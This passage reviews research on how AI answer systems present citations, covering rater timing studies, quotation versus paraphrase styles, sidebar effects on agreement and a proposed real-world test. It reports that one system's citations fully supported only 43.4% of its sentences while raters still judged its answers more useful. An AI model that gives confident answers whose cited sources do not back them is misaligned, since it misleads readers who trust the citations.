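Thirty-one paid raters judged how useful the answers seemed and checked whether the citations supported each sentence, timing themselves with the study's software. Paraphrases took over 40% longer to check than quotations, and sentences from the answer-first system took about three times as long. Raters found that system's answers far more useful than the bare extracts, but its citations fully supported only 43.4% of the sentences. Raters could call an answer useful without knowing whether it was true, so a convincing answer with poor support could score well.

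No style was best for every question. One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The version with quotations gave four statements about the films and their directors and left the reader to work out the answer. The freer version answered no and gave the two nationalities. Worledge and colleagues suggest keeping closer to the sources where mistakes have serious consequences and people need to check often. The systems they tested date from 2024, but checking a conclusion against a source still takes a reader more work than matching a quotation.

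A chatbot could also combine the two by answering in its own words and putting a short quotation beneath each claim. People interviewed by Warren and colleagues suggested such excerpts, and the researchers recommend evidence that expands within the answer rather than in a separate pop-up.

People may not use sources as evidence even when the sources are more visible. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) compared four ways of displaying citations with a version that had none. The citation display had little effect on how credible people found the answers, but a permanent sidebar of sources made them agree more with the claims, which is an improvement only if the claims are right.

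Few people click on citations in everyday use, and a quotation beneath a claim would at least remove the need to. Irons and colleagues and Worledge and colleagues both paid people to check, so neither study tested whether easier checking leads more people to do it. A better test would add quotations to a chatbot that people already use, include some answers that the quotations contradict, and measure how often people notice the contradictions.
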